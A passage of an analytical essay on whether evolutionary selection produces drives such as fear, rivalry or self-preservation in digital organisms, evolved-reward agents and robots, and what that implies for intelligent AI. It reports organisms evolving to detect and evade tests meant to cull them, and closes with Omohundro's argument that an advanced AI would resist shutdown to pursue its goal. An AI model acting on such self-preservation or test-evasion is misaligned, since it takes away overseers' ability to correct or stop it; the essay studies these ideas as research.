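| Random bytes, about half of them valid instructions | 450,000 |

Interaction between programs was therefore not an especially good way to find replicators once the researchers had chosen a suitable mix of bytes. Replicators still needed it to take over, because a program can overwrite another only if the two run together.

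Replicators do not arise in every such world. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes. When they put a replicator into the soup, it often took over, but none appeared from random programs even after billions of runs. A variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator gave the same result. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator matters a great deal, but do not suggest it is the only factor.

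The soup holds a fixed number of programs, so the replicators that did arise could copy themselves only by overwriting other programs. This makes them look aggressive. The bacteria in Lewontin's broth had room to grow, so they could multiply without taking anything from each other.

### Core War, where the score rewards survival

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors try to crash each other in shared memory. Unlike Tierra, it lets any program overwrite any other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and modify warriors, evolving a new one each round to beat the winners of earlier rounds.

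At each moment, the score divides a fixed number of points among the warriors still running. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. The researchers wrote the score so that staying alive and destroying opponents both raise it.

Over many rounds, warriors became better at beating human-written opponents they had not met before. Across 96 separate runs, their results against these opponents also became more alike, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues describe this convergence as weak and visible only across many runs. It suggests that the same pressures can favour similar behaviour in programs that work quite differently inside. On average, the warriors that ran many threads at once did best, since an opponent has to stop every thread to win.

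### A survival drive, or what was left after removal?

Nobody scored programs on survival in Tierra, but every ancestor of a surviving program had copied itself before the reaper removed it. This would be true whether or not any program tended to protect itself. Tierra's programs had no instruction for reading their place in the reaper's queue, so they could not respond to approaching removal. Early in a run, most programs made a single copy and died. A program that made two copies before dying would have spread faster than one that lived ten times as long and made one.

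The replicators in the random soup were just as unprotected. In another 1,000 runs, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues added one hand-written replicator to the random programs, and replicators took over within 128 rounds in only 22 per cent of the runs. Whenever the system placed a replicator second in a pair, the other program could overwrite it. A replicator's pattern of code persisted only because it made copies faster than other programs destroyed them.

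Ofria's organisms come closer to having a drive, because their response to certain inputs saved them from removal. Their observable behaviour was a standing tendency to stop copying when they received particular numbers. A general drive to survive should have carried over to a new threat. But when Ofria changed the inputs, the old response no longer protected the organisms, and they evaded removal again only after selection had favoured a different trick.

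Whether programs have a general drive to survive affects what an experimenter who keeps losing control of them should do next. If individual programs had such a drive and could learn, the same individuals might adapt to a new test. If evasion depends on mutation and selection, a new test should work until a mutant appears that can pass it, so changing the test regularly should delay evasion.

### Does any imperfect cull select for evading it?

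Programs can evolve to evade a cull only if some inherit a better chance of surviving it than others. Suppose that a test for fast copiers misses one in ten purely by chance. The fast copiers it misses may spread, and the cull may fail, but their offspring will be no better at escaping it. This is one reason not to conclude from Ofria's experience that any imperfect method of removing unwanted programs will breed programs that evade it.

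Evasion also requires the unwanted trait to be useful outside the test. Fast copying was useful, so an organism that hid its speed left more descendants than one that was really slow. If Ofria had removed organisms for carrying a useless string of code, those that lost the string would have done as well as those that hid it. Tierra's reaper is imperfect too, since it sometimes removes sound programs for being old. But the obvious way to last longer there is to make fewer errors, which the rule was meant to favour.

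Even when evasion would help a program replicate, the necessary mutations may not occur. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) provides counts that Ofria's story lacks. The researchers evolved 32-byte programs from random code and regularly tested whether each could calculate a given formula. A program that passed became more likely to interact with another program, and so to copy itself. The researchers lowered this probability more for programs that used more steps in the test. Under the heaviest penalty, a program that passed in 50 steps had a 93 per cent chance of interacting, while one that used all 512 had a 30 per cent chance, the same as a program that failed.

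One storage location gave the programs a clue about whether they were being tested. During the test it held the input, which was above zero in 15 cases out of 16, while in real interactions it always held zero. In some simulations, programs evolved to stop early when the number was above zero and to carry on and copy themselves when it was zero. This resembles playing dead, although they still had to calculate the right answer and broke no rule that the researchers cared about. The behaviour became more common as the penalty rose, but the correlation was only 0.21 across 800 runs, and it remained a minority strategy.

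Most of the successful replicators in Cicala and colleagues' experiments relied on one instruction that copies a whole block of memory. When the researchers deleted it and its close relatives from the language, replicators with a more complicated copying loop took over, but much more slowly. Without pressure to solve tasks, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million rounds. The length of the delay depended on how hard the alternative was to find and how much of an advantage it gave.

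## Experiments that evolve the reward function itself

The programs in Tierra and Avida could not learn, but several research groups have evolved agents that can. Evolution determines what these agents find rewarding, and each agent learns during its lifetime how to get it.

These experiments give the most direct evidence on drives, because the genome contains the reward function itself, often as a few numbers that the experimenter can read. If one of those numbers penalises the agent for seeing a predator, the agent has a reward-based drive to avoid that sight, even before it has learned how. By contrast, someone who watches a robot turn off its light near food has to infer a tendency from the behaviour, and may infer the wrong one.

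### An inherited judge

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early version in 1991. Each agent inherited two neural networks, one that chose its actions and another that evaluated the results and trained the first. Batali and Grundy adopted this arrangement in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), but they point out that the original evaluation was fairly simple. The evaluating network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and those two quantities also determined which agents died and which reproduced, so little more had to evolve than a positive evaluation of higher energy.

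Batali and Grundy gave their agents less help. Each world had 16 states and four actions for moving between them, and each state raised fitness by 1, lowered it by 1 or left it unchanged. An agent received only the number of its current state, in binary, so nothing marked a state as food or danger. Over a few hundred generations, populations of 60 agents evolved evaluation networks that favoured good states over bad ones, but even in the easiest world to evaluate, the correlation between inherited evaluations and true fitness values reached only about 0.7.

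Some of the errors were useful. One agent from generation 200 gave high marks to all four beneficial states and low marks to all four harmful ones, but it also gave high marks to three neutral states, including state 14. From state 12 it could reach the harmful state 13 or the neutral states 14 and 15. Because it gave state 14 a high mark, it learned to go there, which kept it out of 13. An accurate evaluation would also have ranked 14 above 13, but by a smaller margin.

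Learning also became less necessary as it led evolution to build in much of the behaviour that the reward used to teach. In one type of agent, newborns in generation 400 did better before any learning than agents in generation 20 had done after 100 rounds of it. When Batali and Grundy instead gave every newborn of this type a random network for choosing actions, so that it had to learn its behaviour from the reward, the inherited evaluations matched true fitness more closely. So the evolution of a reward-based drive depends partly on whether agents can inherit the behaviour directly.

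### Why the best reward can differ from the fitness function

One might expect selection to favour agents that find fitness itself rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, tested this idea by searching for the reward function that makes a learning agent fittest. They define it as

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the life history of an agent that learns from reward r in a randomly drawn world, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over many such lives.

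In their first experiment, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a unit of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry, and each meal kept hunger away for a single step. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and let agents learn from each for 75,000 steps. The best one had these values:

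| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. Thirst lowered its reward by a further 0.04 per step, although the fitness function ignored thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. When the penalty was too large, the agents drank so often that they ate too little.

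A later experiment produced something like curiosity. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) put an agent in a small maze with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The agent could detect a worm only when standing on it. Its reward combined eating with novelty, measured as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action last taken two steps ago scores 0.5, and one taken ten steps ago scores 0.9.

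| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No reward, so random movement | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for fitness ate about one worm in its life. It planned its moves with a model that did not record which corridors the agent had just checked. The model therefore kept predicting food where the agent had found it before, and the agent got stuck. The best reward function gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating, which kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor.

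Another experiment in both papers favoured behaviour resembling play. The agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty when a box was half-open than when it was closed. Agents with this reward function practised opening the empty boxes, so they could already open them when the food appeared.

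Singh and colleagues attribute these results to the agents' limitations. An agent with enough time to learn in a stable world, a suitable learning method and an adequate view of its surroundings would find the fittest behaviour using a simple fitness-based reward. They cite a related argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that an agent that fully understood how its world works would do best by trying to have as many descendants as possible, and that rewards for eating and sex are useful because real agents lack that understanding. An evolved reward therefore partly corrects for the weaknesses of a particular learner, and the same selection could favour a different reward in a better learner.

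The best reward in such a search cannot do worse than fitness, because fitness-based rewards are among the candidates. The informative results are therefore which rewards outperformed fitness and by how much. The researchers searched among candidate reward functions instead of breeding a population. This identifies rewards that selection would favour, but a population that changes by small mutations might not reach them.

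### Prey, predators and four inherited weights

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, bred populations without a fitness function. Their simulated world is a walled square where round prey eat scattered food and larger round predators eat the prey. Whether an agent lives and reproduces depends on its energy.

| | Prey | Predators |
|---|---|---|
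| Source of energy | Food items, worth 1 unit each | Prey, worth 60 per cent of the victim's energy, or about 6 to 10 units |
| Use of energy | Staying alive and moving | Staying alive and moving |
| Death | Energy below zero, or chance, with a risk that rises with age and low energy | The same, and nothing hunts them |
| Energy needed to reproduce | 20 to 30 units | 240 to 260 units |
| Number at the start | 150 | 10 |
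| Maximum number | 450 | 50 |

An agent reproduces without a mate, and its offspring inherits four reward weights, with random changes, but no behaviour. Each newborn starts with a random neural network and uses reinforcement learning to increase the total reward that its reward weights produce. A young prey animal with a strong inherited fear of predators therefore does not at first know how to escape them.

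At every step, an agent receives the reward

r = w_eat × n + 0.01 × w_act × m + 0.1 × w_prey × s_prey + 0.1 × w_pred × s_pred

Here n is the number of items or prey it has just eaten, and m is the force of its movement as a share of the maximum. s_prey and s_pred measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching). The four w's are the inherited weights, which start close to zero and can become positive or negative. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative w_pred in prey "fear", but here the word refers only to this weight and its effect on learning.

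Suppose a prey has the illustrative weights w_eat = 5, w_act = 10, w_prey = 4 and w_pred = −20. It eats one item while moving at half force, with another prey at closeness 0.5 and a predator at closeness 0.6. Its reward is

5 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−20) × 0.6 = 5 + 0.05 + 0.2 − 1.2 = 4.05

| Inherited w_pred | Reward if the prey eats an item | Reward if it eats nothing |
|---|---|---|
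| −20 | 4.05 | −0.95 |
| +20 | 6.45 | 1.45 |

With the negative weight, five steps near the predator without food reduce the prey's reward by 4.75, more than it gained from the meal, so it should learn to take food near a predator only if it can leave quickly. With the positive weight, the prey gains 1.45 per step just by staying close to the predator.

The reward formula contains no term for energy, survival, offspring or being eaten. A prey cannot learn from being caught, so an inherited penalty for seeing predators gives it a warning it could not get from experience. The penalty depends on seeing a predator, not on being in danger. The prey's sensors cover only a 120-degree arc in front of it, so it can end the penalty by turning its back, even with the predator right behind it. In this environment, turning round and driving off usually also takes the prey to safety. The same reward might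 teach the prey to shut its eyes if it could.

### Fear in some populations, company in others

The researchers ran the standard version five times, each from a different random starting point (seed), for 10.24 million steps. Prey went through 473 to 501 generations in that time, and predators only 47 to 59. The design extends a simulation that Kanagawa and Doya published in 2024, in which agents with a similar energy budget evolved rewards for food and movement only. In the new runs, both species evolved a positive reward for eating. Prey also evolved a positive reward for movement in every run, which would encourage them to explore. Among predators, the movement reward became positive in some runs and negative in others. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that predators have more need to save energy because their meals are rarer and harder to catch.

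Fear of predators evolved less consistently. In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for seeing predators, but in the other two the weight was mostly positive. Those two populations had also evolved a strongly positive weight for seeing other prey, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that grouping protected them in place of fear. The predators in those two runs had almost no reward for seeing prey, perhaps because the prey were drawn to them and they hardly needed one.

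Both solutions appeared in one run, where the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. Members of the sociable lineage were mostly attracted to predators and to each other, and lived in larger groups. Members of the fearful lineage had negative weights for both, were more often alone, and reacted more strongly to a predator in front of them. The fearful lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps. Prey born after 9 million steps still formed two clusters, so the sociable lineage had not died out, although the paper's conclusion describes it as having been replaced.

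The evidence on behaviour is somewhat indirect. The researchers measured a prey's reaction as the difference in force between its left and right sides when a predator was close in front of it. This shows how hard the prey turned, but not in which direction. It most likely turned away, given the negative reward. The measure of grouping is more straightforward, since it is based on which prey are near each other.

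A population's survival under predation does not imply that its members find predators aversive. All the prey in these experiments lived under predation and descended from survivors, yet the reward they inherited could favour avoiding predators, seeking company, or even approaching predators.

### Stronger predators, more food and harmful pits

Kanagawa and Doya then changed one pressure at a time. They varied how quickly food reappeared and the size of the predators' mouths, which set how accurately a predator had to aim to catch prey. In another set of runs, they replaced the predators with pits that drained 10 units of energy from an agent.

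| Condition | Runs analysed | Average number of prey | Average number of predators | Evolved rewards of prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5 of 5 | 349 | 23 | Fear in most runs, attraction to other prey in most runs |
| Large mouths | 5 of 6 | 331 | 22 | More fear, more attraction to other prey |
| Less food | 5 of 6 | 375 | 19 | Similar fear, less attraction to other prey |
| More food | 5 of 13 | 342 | 25 | Less fear, with most prey attracted to predators |
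| Pits instead of predators | 5 of 7 | 424 | None | Attraction to pits, avoidance of other agents |

Prey thus evolved stronger fear when predators were better hunters. Extra food did not increase the number of prey, because it ended up supporting more predators. Dangerous predators also made the company of other prey more rewarding, but when food was scarce, prey evolved to avoid each other, presumably because neighbours are also competitors.

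Scarce food did not increase fear, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest this is because it also reduced the number of predators. That cannot fully explain the effect of food, because the world with the most food had the most predators and the least fear. Extinctions were also frequent in that world, and the researchers analysed only 5 of its 13 runs. If populations with certain rewards are more likely to collapse, leaving out the collapsed runs changes the average rewards.

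The same problem affects the strangest result, which is that predators with large mouths mostly evolved a negative reward for eating, although they starved if they did not eat. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a weaker appetite kept them from wiping out their prey. In the one large-mouth run they excluded, the prey population crashed and the predators died out. Just before the crash, those predators had strong rewards for eating and for seeing prey. But a single predator that held back would save prey mainly for its rivals, so selection between individuals should not favour restraint unless those who benefit are close relatives. Chance could also explain the result, because a population of about 22 predators that lasts for some 50 generations can easily drift towards a reward that brings no benefit.

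In all five surviving runs, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits rather than a fear of them. Food was plentiful around the pits, and Kanagawa and Doya suspect that going near them was a dangerous but worthwhile way to get enough food to reproduce. Many agents died close to a pit, while some fell in three or four times and survived. The reward formula has no term for lost energy, so agents felt nothing like pain when they fell in, and only a negative weight for seeing pits could have given them a built-in warning.

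The researchers conclude that active hunting probably played an important part in the evolution of fear, but their comparison cannot isolate its effect because pits, unlike predators, stay still, rarely kill outright, never multiply and have food around them. A better control would change these features separately, for instance by using pits that kill at once or by removing the surplus food beside them. The result does show that damage alone is not enough for selection to produce an aversion to something harmful, since this also depends on what else an agent can gain by approaching it.

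### How much of this could be chance?

The size of an evolved weight is weak evidence about selection in these runs. At each birth, mutation adds random noise that is usually small but occasionally large. If every birth alters every weight, a weight with no effect would typically end up about 15 points above or below zero after 480 generations. In the run with two lineages, many prey had predator weights between −40 and 0, which is not far outside that range.

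Agreement between runs is better evidence. By chance alone, five runs would all end with the same sign one time in 16. The prey's rewards for eating and movement pass this modest test, as does the attraction to pits. Fear does not, because it dominated in three standard runs and attraction in two, a split consistent with chance.

Two other findings suggest that selection did act on fear. The fearful lineage outgrew the sociable one within a single population, and fear became stronger as predators became better hunters. Both findings rest on few independent cases, because thousands of prey in one run may share an ancestor and so count as little more than one observation. The safest conclusion is that predators can produce an inherited fear but do not guarantee it. To measure the effect of chance, an experimenter could add a fifth weight for seeing something irrelevant, such as a painted patch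 of wall, and compare how far it moves from zero with how far the other four do.

### Rewards that the designer writes in

In many simulations described as evolutionary, researchers wrote the social rewards themselves instead of evolving them. For example, in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each agent a string of genes. They defined an agent's reward as its own payoff plus the payoff of each other agent multiplied by the share of genes the two have in common. Two agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 share three quarters of their genes. If helping costs one of them 1 point and gives the other 2, the helper's reward changes by −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, so it should learn to help.

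The agents learned to cooperate with partners who were similar enough and to exploit the rest, with a threshold that matched Hamilton's rule. When the researchers removed the payoffs of others from the reward, every agent stopped cooperating. But the threshold follows from the reward formula by simple algebra, so the experiment shows only that learning agents can find the behaviour that such a reward favours. It does not show whether selection would create the reward.

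The hand-written reward may differ from one that selection would favour. In Hamilton's rule, random members of a population have a relatedness of zero, but Rosseau and colleagues measure relatedness by counting every matching gene. One of their populations contained one agent for each of the 64 combinations of six two-valued genes, so two random members matched at about half of their genes. Their reward makes an agent help a random member whenever the benefit is more than about twice the cost, whereas Hamilton's rule predicts no help.

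*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes how, in nature, evolution changes the internal reward function over generations and individuals learn to pursue that reward within their lifetimes. In the paper's simulation, however, the designers derived a reward from shared genes and gave it to the agents. According to Rosseau and colleagues, the agents learned to survive and reproduce. This is useful for building capable agents, but the designers supplied the drive to spread genes from the start.

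*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (Hu, 2026) simulates agents that meet threats, prey and possible allies, and learn from rewards for physical wellbeing and social standing. Hu assigned some agents a social reward based on dominance and others one based on prestige, which they earn by benefiting others. Outward-directed behaviour such as aggression scored 57 to 79 per cent among the dominance-seekers and 4 to 7 per cent among the prestige-seekers. The agents learned when to be aggressive, since Hu did not program their individual acts, but the difference between the two groups came from the social rewards Hu had chosen. Because no reward in the model evolved, it could not have shown that selection produces a taste for dominance.

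### Was the menu fixed in advance?

Kanagawa and Doya also chose what their agents could find rewarding. Selection could make each of the four weights positive, negative or close to zero, but it could not add a fifth. The agents' sensors detected prey and predators separately, so this distinction did not have to evolve. A critic could say that the experiment shows only how strongly agents come to want things the experimenters had already listed.

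That understates what evolved. The weights began near zero, so selection had to build each reward and determine whether it attracted or repelled. Few designers would have picked some of the results, such as the attraction to pits. Because such results contradict the obvious expectation, they cannot simply reflect what the experimenters expected.

The objection is much stronger for drives missing from the list. The formula had no term for rewarding stored energy, winning a contest, controlling other agents or staying alive. These prey could not have evolved a reward-based drive to hoard or dominate under any selection pressure, so the absence of such drives is no evidence that they are rare. The prey's fear is also not a general drive for self-preservation, because a prey with a strong aversion to predators could still be indifferent to starvation, apart from the reward it gets from eating.

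Selection does not need a short list of weights to produce a workable reward, at least in small worlds. The evaluating networks in Batali and Grundy's experiment could give any score to any of the 16 states, and useful rewards still evolved. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used genetic programming, which evolves pieces of code, to find reward functions, and agents learned better from some of these than from the task's natural reward. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, relaxed a different restriction by letting rewards change during life through learning and expectation. The population in that simulated ecosystem gave up a behaviour that it had at first found rewarding.

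A wider range of possible rewards makes the evolved reward function harder to interpret, though. Batali and Grundy could print an agent's evaluation of every state because there were only 16. If an evolved network evaluated camera images instead, no one could list what it rewards, and the experimenter would again have to infer drives from behaviour. A compromise would be to offer several dozen interpretable candidates for reward, including stored energy, control over others and a few irrelevant sights, and see which weights selection consistently moves in the same direction across runs.

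## What simple evolved agents can show about minds in general

Some simulated prey evolved an attraction to harmful pits, and a Q\*bert network kept making its character jump to its death. Few people who knew only animals would have predicted either result. Cases like these suggest an argument about minds in general:

1. What an evolved agent tends to do depends on its selection regime, meaning the criterion, the environment and the rules of reproduction under which its ancestors evolved.
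2. Experimenters can build regimes that no social animal ever faced.
3. So the drives of social animals come from the particular regimes those animals faced, and not from selection as such.
4. The same would hold for agents with general intelligence.

The conclusion about social animals needs more support than this. Robots bred under different regimes might differ in whether they share food but all avoid damage, and avoiding damage could then still come from selection as such. The argument therefore has to be made separately for each drive, using a regime in which agents could have evolved that drive but did not. The clones with blue lights are such a case for misleading signals. There is no comparable case for a drive to dominate, because Kanagawa and Doya's fixed set of rewards did not include it.

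"Not from selection as such" is also ambiguous. It could mean that selection does not guarantee these drives, or that they are rare across all the selection regimes one could build. The experiments support only the first, weaker reading, because nobody has sampled the possible regimes.

### Accidents that decide what evolves

If the regime alone determined what evolves, populations under the same regime should end up alike. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller tested this in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, using 20 populations of simulated robots. Groups of 20 clones searched for one food source, which a robot could sense only when on top of it. Each robot could shine a blue light and a green one. All populations started from random genomes and evolved for 1,000 generations in identical conditions.

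In all 20 populations, the robots evolved to shine one colour when they were at the food. In nine of them, the robots also shone the second colour where there was no food. The 11 populations with only one signal foraged better, with an average score of 0.196 against 0.168 for the nine with two.

The two groups had begun to diverge within ten generations. When the researchers stopped robots from showing the second colour away from the food, scores fell in the nine populations in every generation after the first, but never significantly in the other 11. A chance difference in early mutations had changed what selection favoured from then on. The less efficient two-signal code persisted, as the less efficient code had in the poison-signalling colonies of 2007. But when ten robots from one population shared an arena with ten from another, the robots with two signals did better, although nobody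 had selected them for resisting competitors.

How far this undermines the argument depends on how specifically we describe a disposition. "Signals at food" evolved 20 times out of 20, and "signals the absence of food" nine times. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) report a similar pattern in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a review of experiments, most of them on microbes. Replicate populations often reach similar overall fitness but differ more in their traits, and more still in their genes. Some outcomes are rare at any level of description. Only one of 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 65,000 generations.

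Blount and colleagues also find that different outcomes become more likely as the starting populations become less closely related. The robots had no evolutionary past, so experiments on them may understate the role of history. In *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History* (2014), O'Donnell, Parigi and colleagues started some populations of Avida programs from ancestors that had evolved with predators and others from ancestors that had evolved without them, then exposed them all to an unfamiliar predator for about 500 generations. In later contests, the populations whose ancestors had lived with predators almost always won. But each group descended from a single earlier population, so some of the difference may come from peculiarities of those two earlier populations.

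In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami moved digital organisms into new environments and found that the organisms' evolutionary history mattered less when the new environment was very different from the old one. Chance also matters less when selection acts on many candidates. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), many self-copying programs could have founded a population, but three of them or their near relatives became the common ancestor in most populations.

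Selection therefore does not determine an agent's dispositions by itself, because evolutionary history also affects them. This does not support the view that selection always produces the drives of animals, since history is another reason the same selection can produce different agents. It also complicates the account of where animal drives come from. Social mammals share ancestors, so some of their common drives may come from an accident in that ancestry as well as from the pressures of living among kin, rivals and predators.

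*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) describes a way to measure how much accidents affect what evolves. An experimenter saves a population at several points in its history, restarts evolution many times from each point with new random numbers, and counts how often the same outcome returns. If a second signal evolved in 45 per cent of restarts from generation 0, 50 per cent from generation 4 and 95 per cent from generation 6, then something between generations 4 and 6 made it very likely. Fitness scores alone may not reveal such a moment, because in the paper's own example the chance of eventual success sometimes rose when fitness did not. The same method could show whether the prey in Kanagawa and Doya's fearful populations were always likely to evolve fear, or whether an early accident made it likely.

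### How strange were the artificial worlds?

A few experimental regimes are unlike anything in nature. Charles Ofria's system removed mutant programs that copied themselves faster than their parents did, and no animal lineage has died out because it reproduced faster than its ancestors. Most of the experimental worlds are much closer to nature. In *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, some robots became "foragers" that always went for energy sources, while others kept track of possible mates. The Lausanne robots encountered food, poison, companions and, in some schemes, kin.

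Designers sometimes supply a central part of an animal's life, such as killing prey, as a single instruction. Predators could evolve in O'Donnell and colleagues' experiment because the programming language included a command that killed the organism in front of the one using it. The researchers kept some populations free of predators by keeping that command out of every genome. They also made attacks fail when the number of prey fell to a set minimum, so predators could not wipe out the prey.

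Designers of artificial evolution experiments tend to copy nature, giving agents a world with food, rivals and dangers. If the agents evolve fear or rivalry, the likeness to animals may come from that world rather than from selection, so these results are not evidence that any evolved mind would resemble an animal. It is more informative when an animal-like drive fails to evolve in such a world, because the designers' copying of nature cannot explain its absence.

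Evidence about a social drive has to come from agents that could affect one another and could have gained by doing so, which makes artificial worlds very unlike our own less informative than they seem. For example, a program that GenProg evolved to sort numbers had no other agents to interact with, so its lack of rivalry or loyalty is unsurprising.

### Real evolution with simulated food

Researchers also disagree about whether evolving programs are a case of evolution or a simulation of it. *The effect of natural selection on the performance of maximum parsimony*, a study that used Avida to test methods of reconstructing family trees, states that Avida's populations "do not simulate evolution; they evolve". *Introduction to digital evolution* argues the same, pointing out that nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals.

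Bullock, in *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, is more sceptical about treating artificial worlds as sources of data. He recounts the complexity scientist John Casti's proposal to test whether a Super Bowl result was a fluke by replaying the match many times in a football video game. The replays would show how the programmers had modelled the teams, which might have little to do with how the teams really played. Bullock thinks artificial worlds can still help scientists develop theories. Huneman similarly holds that such simulations offer only candidate explanations of patterns in nature. Practitioners know about these doubts. *Evolved digital ecosystems* (2013) puts "experimental" in quotation marks because not everyone accepts that digital results carry over to biology, though it adds that biologists have since confirmed some effects first seen in digital organisms.

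Both sides can be right, because a simulation is always a simulation of something in particular. *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) argues for this reason that digital evolution simulates organic evolution in one sense and is an instance of evolution in another. Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, reaches a compatible view by looking at a laboratory experiment on 12 populations of bacteria. Researchers used it to draw conclusions about mutation rates in disease-causing bacteria and about sudden changes in the fossil record, though the bacteria in the flasks were much less like the fossil organisms than like disease-causing bacteria. Parke concludes that whether a study is called an experiment or a simulation does not by itself determine how much its result is worth.

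Tierra's programs are therefore direct evidence about selection itself, because they meet Lewontin's conditions. The robots are only a model when the question is why birds give false alarms. Kanagawa and Doya's experiment is partly a real case of selection and partly a model, since its reward weights really were inherited and selected, but the researchers programmed how the food and the predators behaved.

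### From thirty connections to general intelligence

The last step of the argument extends the result to agents with general intelligence, where an older thesis is relevant. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and it could be as odd as counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom allows for exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

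The experiments examine which dispositions selection produces. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it could be true even if selection always led to the same few goals. Bostrom expects that an intelligent alien, having evolved, might well have motives related to food, injury, predators and offspring, while an artificial mind need not care about any of them. An artificial mind that people had evolved falls between these two cases. The robot experiments suggest that having evolved would not be enough reason to expect it to share the alien's motives, because such motives depend on what a mind's ancestors faced.

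The experiments give little support to the orthogonality thesis itself, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. They show at most that agents with very little intelligence can have different goals. The controllers in the blue-light experiment had only 30 connections and no general cognition that a drive could be combined with. These robots had behavioural drives, but nobody has shown that they represented goals.

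The pattern might change in more intelligent agents, perhaps because only a few selection regimes can produce general intelligence. If it evolves only among individuals that must keep outwitting and cooperating with one another, every generally intelligent product of evolution would have social ancestors, however varied the simple ones are. Intelligence may also alter what selection favours, since the best inherited reward in the experiments by Singh and colleagues depended on the learner's limitations. Experiments on robots with 30 connections are too simple to test either possibility.

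They can still refute a universal claim, because "selection always produces this drive" covers simple agents too.

| Universal claim | Counterexample | What a defender could still maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Selection produces avoidance of death | The Q\*bert character jumped to its death repeatedly | It does so where death is costly enough |
| Rivalry over space produces misleading signals | Clones lit up beside food that had room for only eight of ten | It does so among unrelated rivals selected one by one |
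| Harm produces aversion | Prey evolved a reward for seeing pits that drained their energy | It does so where approaching the harm brings no gain |

Every fallback in the last column names a particular pressure, so a defender who adopts one has accepted that selection alone is not enough. The defender could instead restrict the claim to intelligent agents. The experiments would not refute that version, but the defender would have to explain what intelligence adds.

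### Stories chosen because they surprised people

A single sound counterexample can refute a universal claim, but it can't show what usually happens. Much of the best-known evidence comes from a collection by Lehman and colleagues. The organisers asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 as "greatest hits". That fraction reflects the editors' choices, so it can't be used to estimate how often evolving agents exploit loopholes or behave unlike animals.

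The diversity of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected shows that many groups have met at least one surprise, but not what share of runs produced one. Lehman and colleagues take it as a sign that surprises are common and widespread. But if 1,000 teams each ran one experiment, they could easily supply 32 good stories whether 100 or 900 of them met a surprising exploit.

Surprise also depends on what the researcher expected. A team that expected its robots to avoid damage, and saw them do so, had no surprise to report, so the collection leaves out ordinary animal-like behaviour. But the selection is not biased in only one direction, because the collection also has a category for unexpected likeness to biology. One example is a simulated swimmer with a small, useless "fin" on its back. An ancestor had acquired a large block there by chance, and since mutations could never remove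 a body part completely, evolution shrank it and moved it out of the way.

Some of the anecdotes come from experiments in which researchers counted the outcomes. In one, Richard Lenski and colleagues found that Avida programs able to test whether two numbers were equal evolved in about half of the populations. Counts like this are much better evidence than a story, but they come from repeated runs of one design, so they provide little evidence about designs that nobody has tried.

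### A route to self-protection that bypasses selection

Intelligent agents might come to share some drives for a reason unrelated to their ancestors. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if somebody turns it off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent it, even if it places no value on its own existence.

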